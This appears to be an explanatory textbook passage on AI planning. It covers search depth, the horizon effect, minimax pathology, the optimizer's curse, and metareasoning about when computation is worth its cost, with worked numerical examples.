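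Suppose the courier's software has run 100 simulations of three routes with $c$ = 1.4. It has tried the northern route 60 times with an average result of 0.6, the central route 30 times with an average of 0.5, and the southern route 10 times with an average of 0.2. The scores are 0.98, 1.04 and 1.11, so the software simulates the southern route next. That route has the lowest average, but it has only been tried ten times. If two more simulations leave its average unchanged, its score falls below the central route's, and the software simulates the central route next. Over many simulations, the northern route is tried most often. When time runs out, this version of the software picks the route with the highest average.

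The resulting tree may extend thirty steps along a promising line and two steps along the others. This lets the program handle far more possible plans than it could list. But it rarely returns to an action after a few bad results, so it may miss a good plan that looks poor at first.

### Trouble just past the horizon

In the 1970s, Hans Berliner, a chess champion and computer scientist, described the *horizon effect*, in which a program with a fixed search depth postpones a loss beyond that depth and evaluates the position as if it had avoided the loss. Suppose a chess program looks four turns ahead and its bishop is trapped, so that the opponent will capture it on the fourth turn. The program can first offer a pawn that the opponent has to take, which delays the loss of the bishop until the sixth turn. Within four turns, the program loses 1 point if it offers the pawn and 3 if it doesn't,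 so it offers the pawn. The bishop is still trapped afterwards, so the program may give up a second pawn for the same reason and then lose the bishop as well.

The mistake comes from the estimate the program makes when it stops searching. It counts the pieces on the board at the fourth turn and gives a bishop that is about to be captured the same value as a safe one. Chess programmers reduce the problem by searching further wherever a capture is pending, but the extended search can still miss a threat that develops slowly.

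Wang and colleagues construct a worst case for agents that count everything beyond their planning horizon as zero. The agent repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which gives a reward $R_{max}$ exactly one step beyond the agent's horizon. Both paths look equally good when it chooses, and the tie-break picks the wrong one. By the time the reward would come within the horizon, the agent can't switch paths. In a task of $H$ steps, an agent with a horizon of $k$ steps loses $R_{max} \times \lfloor (H-1)/(k+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Over 40 steps, a horizon of 3 loses nine rewards and a horizon of 10 loses three.

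### When deeper search chooses worse

Around 1980 Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which looking further ahead makes the choice of move worse. For decades nearly everyone who wrote game programs had assumed that it would help, as the horizon effect suggests. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) reported an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random.

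One example is a game the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented to study the efficiency of search. Each square on the board is randomly marked as a win for one player or the other. The first player cuts the board into vertical strips and keeps one, the second cuts that strip into horizontal pieces and keeps one, and they continue in turn until a single square is left, which decides the winner. If a search stops before the end of the game, a natural estimate of how good a position is for a player is the share of the remaining squares that are wins for that player.

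Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated 3,200 such games for each setting and recorded how often a program preferred a winning move to a losing one. Guessing would succeed half the time. He also tested a modified game in which similar positions tend to have similar prospects. With five possible moves per turn and seven turns left, the results were:

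| Search depth | Pearl's game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.998 |

In Pearl's game, each extra turn of search made the choice slightly worse until the program searched six turns ahead, which was close enough to the end for it to choose correctly every time. With only two moves per turn, deeper search helped in both games.

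Nau's theorem explains how this can happen. Suppose the estimate gives any position the highest possible score with a probability of 30%, independently of the other positions, and each turn offers five moves. A position two turns earlier, just after our player has moved, receives the highest score if every reply by the opponent leaves our player at least one move to a top-scored position. The chance of this is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, for one reply and $0.83^5$, or about 40%, for all five. Repeating the calculation gives 66% four turns earlier and 98% six turns earlier. Nearly every available move then has the same score, and the program has to pick among them at random. If the initial probability is high enough (above about 24.5% with five moves), the chance of a tie approaches certainty as the search deepens.

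Pearl's game doesn't meet every condition of the theorem, but the same problem occurs there. Nau (1982) had already found, in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, that the problem persists even though the estimate becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

Chess is different because a single move usually changes the position only a little, so neighbouring positions have similar strengths, as in Nau's modified game. Chess can also end suddenly, and a deep search can find some of these endings and evaluate them exactly. Nau cites Pearl's result that scattering early endings through a tree stops deeper search from making play worse. Without early endings, preventing this would require the estimate's error to fall by more than half with each extra turn of search. Luštrek, in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives positions a range of values instead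 of only "win" and "loss", and finds that deeper search then usually helps. Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that search deeper have almost always played better.

The problem also arises without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where a single character looks for a route. But the strongest evidence comes from artificial games with many options and unrelated outcomes, and real planning problems usually have more structure. It seems reasonable to expect deeper search to help in most of them, though this is an empirical expectation rather than a theorem.

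Nau also tried passing scores back by treating each estimate as the probability of a win and combining the probabilities, without assuming that either player would follow the estimates exactly. This method avoided the trouble in Pearl's game and made the correct decision more often there, but in a tournament of 3,200 games it won only slightly more often than the standard method.

### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

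An agent that compares many plans tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. This happens even if its estimates are right on average, because overestimating a plan makes it more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) analyse this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

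The disappointment shrinks if one option really is better than the rest. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21, and the choice is right 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) first published 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of an error in their simulation, and the figures here are their corrected ones.

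Planners are especially prone to this effect because they compare so many options. With 30 equally good options, the highest estimate is on average about two standard deviations too high. Long plans also accumulate errors. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calculates the effect of adding up noisy numbers along several paths and picking the path with the highest total. If all the paths are equally good and each step adds an independent, normally distributed error, the expected overestimate grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 30 plans of 40 steps, it is about 13 times the standard deviation of the error in a single step, and half of it is present after ten steps.

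An agent can make a small version of the same mistake in the simulator problem. Suppose it runs ten steps and treats the signal as certain, scoring the long plan at 1 after a favourable signal and at 0 after an unfavourable one. Half the time the signal is favourable, so the agent takes the long plan and expects 1. Otherwise it takes the safe plan and expects 0.6. Before any deduction for running the simulator, it expects an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. But the signal is right only 75% of the time, so the agent actually gets an average of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675.

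The agent's scores are right on average, since half of the simulations score 1 and half end well. It is disappointed because it acts on a score only when the score is high. In this case it still chooses correctly between the two plans, because 0.75 is more than 0.6. If the safe plan paid 0.8, the agent would wrongly reject it after every favourable signal. Its overconfidence also affects how long it thinks. It expects 0.8, which is what an agent would average after running all 40 steps, so it sees no reason to continue. (How an agent should weigh more thinking against its cost is the subject of the next section.)

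Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. In the simulator problem, this means replacing 1 with 0.75 and 0 with 0.25. When values and errors follow normal distributions, the agent moves each estimate towards the average value of similar options, and it moves less reliable estimates further. Suppose the values of similar options average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A long plan has an estimate of 1.2 with an error standard deviation of 2, and a short plan has an estimate of 0.9 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected estimates are 0.24 for the long plan and 0.72 for the short plan, so the agent should prefer the short plan.

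The correction depends on knowing how good options of this kind usually are. A hierarchical model can estimate this from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did the blogger in a paper on decision trees published a year later. The approach works less well for a planner whose current options have little in common with anything it has tried before.

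### Shorter horizons for uncertain models

An agent that learns its world model from experience may do better with a short planning horizon, even with unlimited computation. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this as overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small data set. They measure the agent's success with a discount factor $\gamma_{eval}$ but let the agent plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

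If γ is 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors in its model of what happens next don't affect its choice. As γ rises, predictions matter more, and more policies could be best under some model. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies. If no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward in any state, only one policy can be best at γ = 0, but typically at least 256 can be at high values of γ. The agent then has more ways to pick a policy that fits its data but performs poorly in the world.

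For a model learned from $n$ samples of each action in each state, with known rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be best. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_{eval}$. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on a learned model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. A moderate γ can therefore give the lowest total. The bound is too loose for choosing γ. With $\gamma_{eval}$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the loss from short-sightedness alone could reach 97.5, out of a maximum possible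 reward of 100 (taking $R_{max}$ as 1).

In their experiments, they generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. They measured success with a discount factor of 0.99, equivalent to a horizon of about 100 steps, but the best discount factor for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, equivalent to only two or three steps. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem. Two or three steps shouldn't be taken as typical, because the consequences of an action quickly blur together in random problems like these.

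Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Monte Carlo tree search, even though its model was accurate. In a task about a robot collecting rock samples, they ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. An intermediate planning depth always gave the best results, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. With few simulations, the program's estimates of distant outcomes are so rough that using them leads to worse decisions than ignoring them.

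Later work has mostly refined this result. *POMRL* (2022) finds that better prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, as more data does. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that can't see the whole state. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari return to accurate models and ask which features of a problem limit the loss from looking only a short way ahead.

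The best horizon may also vary within a single task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) train an agent to estimate how quickly its model's errors build up around each state. The agent plans further ahead where the model is reliable, and they report that this makes it learn considerably more efficiently.

In a recent test, *HaM-World* kept learned models fixed and changed only the planning horizon. The best results came at 6 to 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual setting, even though planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The paper attributes the decline to errors that compound over longer predictions. The planner's fixed number of samples may also have contributed, since longer plans are harder to search well.

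### Do language models choose one step at a time?

Wang and colleagues argue that language-model agents fail on long tasks because they don't look ahead at all. In their account, an agent that reasons step by step follows a *step-wise greedy* policy. It scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one.

They test this on questions whose answers lie several links away in a knowledge graph, a database of facts arranged as a network. The agent starts at an entity named in the question and chooses which link to follow, then chooses again from the next entity. For every question, the researchers supply a part of the graph that contains a path to the answer, so missing information can't explain a failure. They keep the language model and the rest of the agent fixed and change only how it chooses:

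- The *single-step* agent follows the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates two steps for each option and compares the totals.
- FLARE, their own method, uses Monte Carlo tree search with 16 simulations of up to three steps. A language model compares whole simulated paths, the results change the values of earlier choices, and the agent takes one step before planning again.

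Averaged over four language models and two agent designs, the percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions were:

| | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

The method sometimes mattered more than the model. LLaMA 3.1 8B with FLARE outscored the much larger GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of the six comparisons, and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth.

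Wang and colleagues also identified *myopic traps*, first steps that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. The single-step agent fell into a trap 55.6% of the time, the lookahead agent 23.6% and FLARE 17.8%. After its first mistake, the single-step agent reached the answer in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 29.7% for FLARE. But beam search fell into traps 71.9% of the time, more often than the single-step agent, and still answered more questions correctly. Avoiding traps on the first step therefore can't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

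Their theoretical case consists of three propositions. The first is that a step-wise greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. If it prefers action *a* to action *b*, one can build a world in which *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward of any size on the next step. The second is that beam search can fail in the same way, because a world may contain more attractive dead ends than the beam can hold, and the agent then discards the good path before finding the reward. The third is that one step of lookahead is enough to solve such problems. In the proof, one step of lookahead includes both the immediate reward and the next one, so this agent has a planning horizon of two steps.

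These propositions depend on the score containing no useful information about the future. If an agent scored each action by its true long-run value, choosing greedily at each step would be optimal, by the Bellman equation. The one-step case of the lookahead bound shows that greedy choice is also close to optimal when the estimates are nearly right. So the propositions show that greedy choice is dangerous when the scores are short-sighted. Only experiments can show whether a particular language model's preferences are short-sighted.

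The experiments don't settle whether models trained to reason at length look ahead. On the graph questions, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two LLaMA models, all released in 2024. None was trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. A model with such training can describe several possible futures in its reasoning, compare them and abandon a bad idea before acting. If those descriptions are accurate and affect its choice, the model is looking ahead, even without a separate search program. Training that rewards success on whole tasks may also teach a model to prefer actions with good long-run results.

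Wang and colleagues reply that this kind of training does the planning in advance and leaves the agent without an explicit way to revise its early choices as it acts. Their own results only weakly support that objection. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, and FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. The difference between the last two is less than one task in 200. Wang and colleagues also credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, which is hard to reconcile with calling reasoning in general step-wise greedy.

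The label fits the single-step agent that Wang and colleagues built, and perhaps many older language-model agents, but it is probably too strong for current reasoning models. A fairer test would give such a model the same graphs and the same amount of computation as FLARE and count how often it takes the traps. Even a good result would not show how well the model performs when the consequences of actions are harder to simulate, because the graphs are deterministic and fully laid out.

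## Deciding how long to think before acting

The courier could spend all morning looking for the best order for her twelve addresses, but she delivers nothing while she looks. An agent with a fixed planning horizon ignores this delay. If the horizon is five steps, it looks five steps ahead even when the choice hardly matters or the answer is already obvious. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop, and researchers have mostly studied it as a decision problem in its own right.

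### Rationality that counts the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much reasoning that takes, while type II rationality means acting in a way that accounts for the time and computation reasoning uses (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989, *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*). Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe a more demanding version, in which a type II agent chooses optimally what to compute before it acts. An agent can easily make some allowance for the time and computation it uses, but finding the optimal allowance may be harder than making the original decision.

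Leonard Savage doubted that decision theory could account for the cost of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a draft of his 1967 paper, which uses the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Savage said he was inclined to believe that including the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't show it.

### What a computation is worth

A computation has no effect on the world except through what the agent does afterwards. The *value of computation* is therefore the expected improvement in the action chosen, less the cost of computing. If the agent will act straight after a computation $C$, its value is

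$$\text{VOC}(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - \text{cost}(C)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the payoff the agent now expects from action $i$, and $\mu_i'$ is what it will expect once it has the result. A computation that can't change which action looks best has a negative value, because it costs something and improves nothing.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used a more general definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. Their value of computation assumes the agent can keep computing after $C$ for as long as that is worthwhile, and it subtracts a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent should stop when no computation has a positive value, and then take the action that looks best.

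Horvitz and colleagues apply this idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If they aren't, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program's medical knowledge implies some probability of respiratory failure, but calculating it exactly may take too long. So the program works with a range of probabilities that the full calculation might produce, and narrows this range as it computes. Using the ventilator is the better choice if the probability is above a certain threshold. More computing is worthwhile only if it might move the estimate across that threshold and the benefit outweighs the harm from waiting.

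They also define the *expected value of perfect computation* as what the agent would gain if it received the complete answer instantly, with no penalty for computing. In the simulator problem this is 0.2, the average payoff with penalty-free computation minus the average payoff with no computation.

### Choosing computations as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues turn the choice of computations into a Markov decision process, the same kind of problem as the courier's choice between delivering and charging. The states are the agent's beliefs, which depend on the results it has computed so far. The actions are the available computations, plus stopping. Each computation costs $c$, and stopping pays the expected value of the best-looking action. The Bellman equation for this *metalevel decision problem* is

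$$V(b) = \max\left\{\max_i \mu_i(b),\;\; \max_C\left[-c + \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b, C)\,V(b')\right]\right\}$$

where $b$ is the current belief state and $b'$ is a belief state that might follow computation $C$. The left-hand option is to stop and act, and the right-hand option is to compute something and then face the same choice again.

In the simulator problem, let each step cost $c$ = 0.006, and suppose the agent learns nothing useful between the signal at step 10 and the ending at step 40. Backward induction starts with the decision after the signal:

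- After a favourable signal, the long plan has a 75% chance of success, so stopping is worth 0.75. Running the other 30 steps would let the agent switch to the safe plan if the ending is bad, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. But those steps cost 0.18, which leaves 0.72, so the agent should stop.
- After an unfavourable signal, the safe plan is worth 0.6. Finishing the run would give an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, or 0.52 after costs. Again the agent should stop.
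- Before any steps, the agent can take the safe plan for 0.6. Ten steps would cost 0.06 and leave it with 0.75 or 0.6, equally often. The average is 0.675, or 0.615 after costs, so the ten steps are worth running.

Running all 40 steps regardless of the signal would net 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, which is worse than not thinking at all. The best policy gains only 0.015 over taking the safe plan immediately. The 0.06 already spent doesn't affect the decision after the signal, because the agent can't recover it.

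The best policy changes with the cost per step:

| Cost per step | Best policy | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | run all 40 steps | 0.720 |
| 0.004 | run 10, and finish only if the signal is favourable | 0.650 |
| 0.006 | run 10, then choose | 0.615 |
| 0.008 | take the safe plan immediately | 0.600 |

When the penalty for computation is 0.004, the agent checks a favourable signal more carefully than an unfavourable one. After either signal, it has a 25% chance of choosing wrongly if it acts immediately. Mistakenly taking the long plan loses 0.6, while mistakenly taking the safe plan loses 0.4. Finishing the run is therefore worth 0.15 after a favourable signal and 0.10 after an unfavourable one. The penalty for finishing is 0.12 in both cases, so the agent finishes only after a favourable signal.

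Hay and colleagues prove that, in general, the average number of computations an optimal agent runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, the utility deducted for each computation. In the simulator problem at $c$ = 0.006, this limit is 0.2/0.006, or about 33 steps, which rules out the full run without working through the cases.

The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent should sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. One option yields a reward of 1 with a probability of one half. Another yields 1 with a probability of either one third or two thirds, which the agent considers equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts 0.006 from its reward. Its best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. The next simulation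 cancels a lead of one with a probability of 4/9, so no fixed number of simulations is sure to be enough. (Hay and colleagues give one third as the chance of returning to a tie after two simulations, but the numbers in their example imply 4/9.) Learning the true probability would add 1/12 to the expected reward, slightly less than 14 simulations subtract. In roughly one in 300 decisions, the score is tied after 14 simulations. The agent has then spent more than the answer was worth, but it should still continue because it faces the same choice as at the start.

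Which plan an agent should examine first can also depend on the value of a fallback that needs no examination. In another of their examples, plan A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and plan B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. Examining a plan reveals its value but subtracts 0.2 from the final payoff. If the fallback is worth −2, the agent should examine plan A first, which gives an average payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with plan B. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with plan B, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for plan A. A method that scores each plan separately and examines the one with the highest score can't always be optimal, because it would choose the same plan in both cases.

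Many tree-search programs do use such scores. The formula for Monte Carlo tree search in the previous section comes from the theory of *bandit problems*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines. The gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, but simulating a bad plan takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore argue that bandit formulas avoid unpromising plans too much. The formulas also lack a rule for when to stop simulating.

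Hay and colleagues tested an alternative in a program that plays Go on a small board. Before each move, the program estimated an upper limit on how much simulating each option further could improve its choice. It stopped simulating when this limit was low enough and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary version. The advantage was greatest for medium budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were very few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many. They found a good stopping threshold by playing trial games, since the theory doesn't give the value of saving a simulation for a later move.

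### Judging one computation at a time

The metalevel problem is usually too large to solve, so programs often simplify it by valuing each computation as if they had to act immediately afterwards. Hay and colleagues call this the *myopic* policy.

In the simulator problem, an agent following the myopic policy never starts computing. The first step lowers the payoff by 0.006 and provides no information, so its value is −0.006. The agent gets 0.6 instead of 0.615. A designer could fix this by treating the first ten steps as a single computation, but would have to know in advance that the signal comes at step 10.

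An agent can also stop too early when every computation is informative. Suppose a safe option has utility 0.7, and a risky plan has utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The plan's probability of success is unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the agent's initial estimate is 0.5. One successful simulation raises the estimate to 0.67, which is still below 0.7, and a second raises it to 0.75. No single simulation can change the choice, so a myopic agent, which looks only one simulation ahead, runs none. A better policy is to simulate once, and again if the first simulation succeeds. Two successes occur a third of the time and raise expected utility by 0.05, for an average gain of about 0.017. The policy runs 1.5 simulations on average, so if each reduces utility by 0.006, the average loss is 0.009, which is less than the gain.

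Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic policy does, so myopic judgement can't lead an agent to think for too long. They also prove that the optimal policy stops if the myopic policy would stop now and in every belief state the agent could reach later. For the risky plan above, the second result implies that an optimal agent never runs more than $0.7 \times 0.3/0.006 - 3 = 32$ simulations.

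Their remedy, the *blinkered* policy, considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action. In the simulator problem this is enough to find the best policy, since only the long plan needs further computation. In a test with 25 uncertain options and a wide range of costs, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every alternative. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

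Still, the myopic assumption can work well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, found it "untenable in general" but used it in an Othello program. The program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions in the same way, and examined significantly fewer positions. One likely reason is that the standard search doesn't estimate the value of its computations at all, so even a crude estimate could save a lot of wasted effort.

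### Reasoning about reasoning

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. The calculation for the simulator problem took about a dozen sums and improved the average payoff by 0.015. If the computing time for those sums had reduced the payoff by more than that, the agent would have done better to take the safe plan without doing them. But to find that out, it would have to estimate the value of doing the sums, which takes more computation, and so on without end.

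One way to avoid the regress is to do most of the work in advance. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) consider a program whose answer has a value of $1 - e^{-kt}$ after $t$ seconds, so that it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Delay costs $c$ per second. The program should stop when another moment's improvement is worth exactly as much as the delay costs, which happens at

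$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}$$

With $k$ = 0.1 and $c$ = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles, the program should stop after only 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. Horvitz and Breese also count the time it takes to use the formula, which they set at a hundredth of a second. Because this is so short, the regress of deciding how long to deliberate does no harm here. But the program can use the formula only if it already knows how quickly its answer will improve.

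Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study the general problem, in which the world may change while the agent thinks. A Mars rover, for example, might have to choose a route as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the agent either follows its current policy or waits and runs its planning program a little longer. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and the planning program's progress, so Lin and colleagues model the choice as another Markov decision process, whose states combine the two.

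They prove that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem with the same program. The proof gives a procedure:

1. Run the planning program to the end and record every internal state it passes through.
2. Pair each of these internal states with each state of the world.
3. Solve the resulting decision process with a standard method.

As they point out, this is useless to an agent that wants to save time. By the end of the first step, the agent already has the finished plan and no longer needs to know when to stop planning. If it doesn't run the program to the end, it has to know in advance how the program will progress. And since the metareasoning takes longer than the planning, the agent must also decide how long to spend on the metareasoning, which brings back the regress.

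Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Their planning program keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, lowers these limits as it runs, and recommends the action with the lowest limit. For the metareasoner, they assume that the next round of planning will lower each limit by some fraction of its last drop, the same for every action, and that the agent will never plan again after that round.

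Suppose the limits for two routes are 100 and 104, and the last round lowered them by 2 and 10. Assume the next round will lower both by the same fraction of those amounts, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the fraction is more than half, the second route will have the lower limit. After the round, the expected limit is 99 for the current choice, the first route, and 98 for whichever route then has the lower limit. Another round is worth running if it costs less than the difference of 1.

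They tested the method on a grid of 10,000 cells with strong winds. In the basic version, the agent's starting policy reached the goal with an average total penalty of 1,089, while the best policy would have had a penalty of 104 if planning carried no penalty. The new method did better than every simple rule for when to plan, even when those rules were tuned to the task. It did much worse in the version where the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it was thinking. There the agent needed to move after at most about three rounds of planning, but it sometimes planned for longer and got stuck.

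Lin and colleagues also tried to predict several rounds of thinking at once. Performance got worse because prediction errors accumulated, much as they do for a planner with an unreliable world model.

There is a best amount of thinking despite the regress. In the simulator problem at $c$ = 0.006, it is ten steps, whether or not the agent can work that out. But any real agent has to follow a stopping rule that it doesn't evaluate at the time. It might learn the rule from experience or get it from its designer, who can compare whole programs in advance (the idea behind bounded optimality).

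### How people decide how much to plan

People seem to learn when planning is worth the effort. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, recruited 208 people online to guide a spider through a maze. Each place in the maze hid a number of points to gain or lose, and participants could pay to reveal a number by clicking on it before they chose a path. The researchers counted each click as one unit of planning. Everyone completed 35 rounds in one of four versions of the task. The hidden numbers were either large (from −1,000 to 100) or small (from −6 to 6), and a click cost either 1 point or 5. The average numbers of clicks per round were:

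| | Click costs 5 | Click costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | 5.58 | 5.69 |
| Small numbers | 0.64 | 2.59 |

People clicked more over time when the numbers were large and less when they were small. The size of the deduction for each click made a clear difference only when the numbers were small. This fits the theory, because losing a few points hardly matters to someone trying to avoid a loss of 1,000.

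In the version with small numbers and a large deduction per click, the best policy is never to click. A hidden number is equally likely to be −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6. Revealing it lets a player seek out a positive number or avoid a negative one, which adds at most 2 points on average, but each click deducts 5. People came close to the best policy, averaging 0.64 clicks. However, He and colleagues excluded 15 participants who never clicked, on the grounds that they hadn't planned. Any of them who played this version had followed the best policy, so excluding them would make the group look slightly worse than it was.

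He and colleagues also compared models of how people learn this. Their results suggest that people adjust their planning strategies directly by trial and error, helped by an internal reward for useful information. In the model, this reward is the value of the new best path minus the value of the old one, with both values based on what the person now knows. In the simulator problem, the agent would receive 0.15 for a favourable signal, which changes its choice, and nothing for an unfavourable one. The average is 0.075, which equals the value of the ten steps before any deduction for running them. People who learned from such rewards could plan about the right amount without calculating the value of a computation, so they would also avoid the regress.

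The experiment makes planning visible by replacing it with clicking. Each click reveals a number that participants could not have worked out by thinking, so clicking resolves empirical uncertainty, whereas planning resolves logical uncertainty. The two have the same structure in the theory, but people may be better at judging whether to buy information at a stated price than at noticing that another minute of thought isn't worthwhile.

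Limited computation may also explain how people simplify problems. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people set subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the final goal. In his example, a computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but they need far less computation and memory. They memorise up to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

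### Knowing in advance what thinking will reveal

People needed practice to click the right amount in the spider maze, whereas an agent that already knew the maze's probabilities would have done so from the first round. The theory of metareasoning covers little of this learning stage. In Hay and colleagues' definition, the agent starts with probabilities for the result of every computation it could run, and for how each result bears on the payoffs. Horvitz and Breese assume that the program knows how fast its answers improve. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) analyse how to divide thinking time between problems, and take as given how performance on each problem will improve with time.

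The theory can lead an agent to a bad decision if these assumptions are slightly wrong. In the simulator problem at $c$ = 0.006, the ten steps are worth running only if the signal is right more than 72% of the time. Suppose an agent believes the signal is right 75% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. It runs the ten steps and nets 0.59 on average, which is less than it would get by taking the safe plan immediately.

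The agent could measure the signal's reliability by running simulations to the end and counting how often the signal was right. With about 300 full runs, it could distinguish 75% from 70% with reasonable confidence. If it used these runs for real decisions, it would net 0.56 each time instead of 0.6, for a total loss of 12. If the signal was right 75% of the time, the agent would then gain 0.015 per decision, so it would need 800 more decisions to recover the loss. Learning how much to think is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that will face many similar problems, such as a courier who plans a route every day, and not for someone planning a single large project.

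Ordinary probabilities also cause a problem when used for the results of computations, because they assume logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient agent never has a reason to compute. Metareasoning theory avoids this by treating a computation's result as an observation the agent hasn't made yet. This works well for simulations with random moves, which resemble repeated tosses of a biased coin. It works less well for deterministic programs, where one result may settle another, as with the two computers that run the same program. An agent that ignored this would overestimate what it could learn by running both.

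## Choosing the best program for a limited machine

A courier who decides every morning how long to plan her route spends time on that decision as well as on the planning. Her dispatcher could instead test several planning routines once on last year's deliveries and give her the one that did best. Russell and Subramanian build a theory on this idea by asking which program an agent should run. The program then determines both how long the agent thinks and what it does.

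### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer might want an agent to have. In the simulator problem at *c* = 0.006, they lead to different results:

- *Perfect rationality* means maximising expected utility at every instant, which would average 0.8.
- *Calculative rationality* means eventually returning the choice that would have been rational when deliberation began. A calculatively rational agent runs all 40 steps and then chooses correctly, which nets 0.56.
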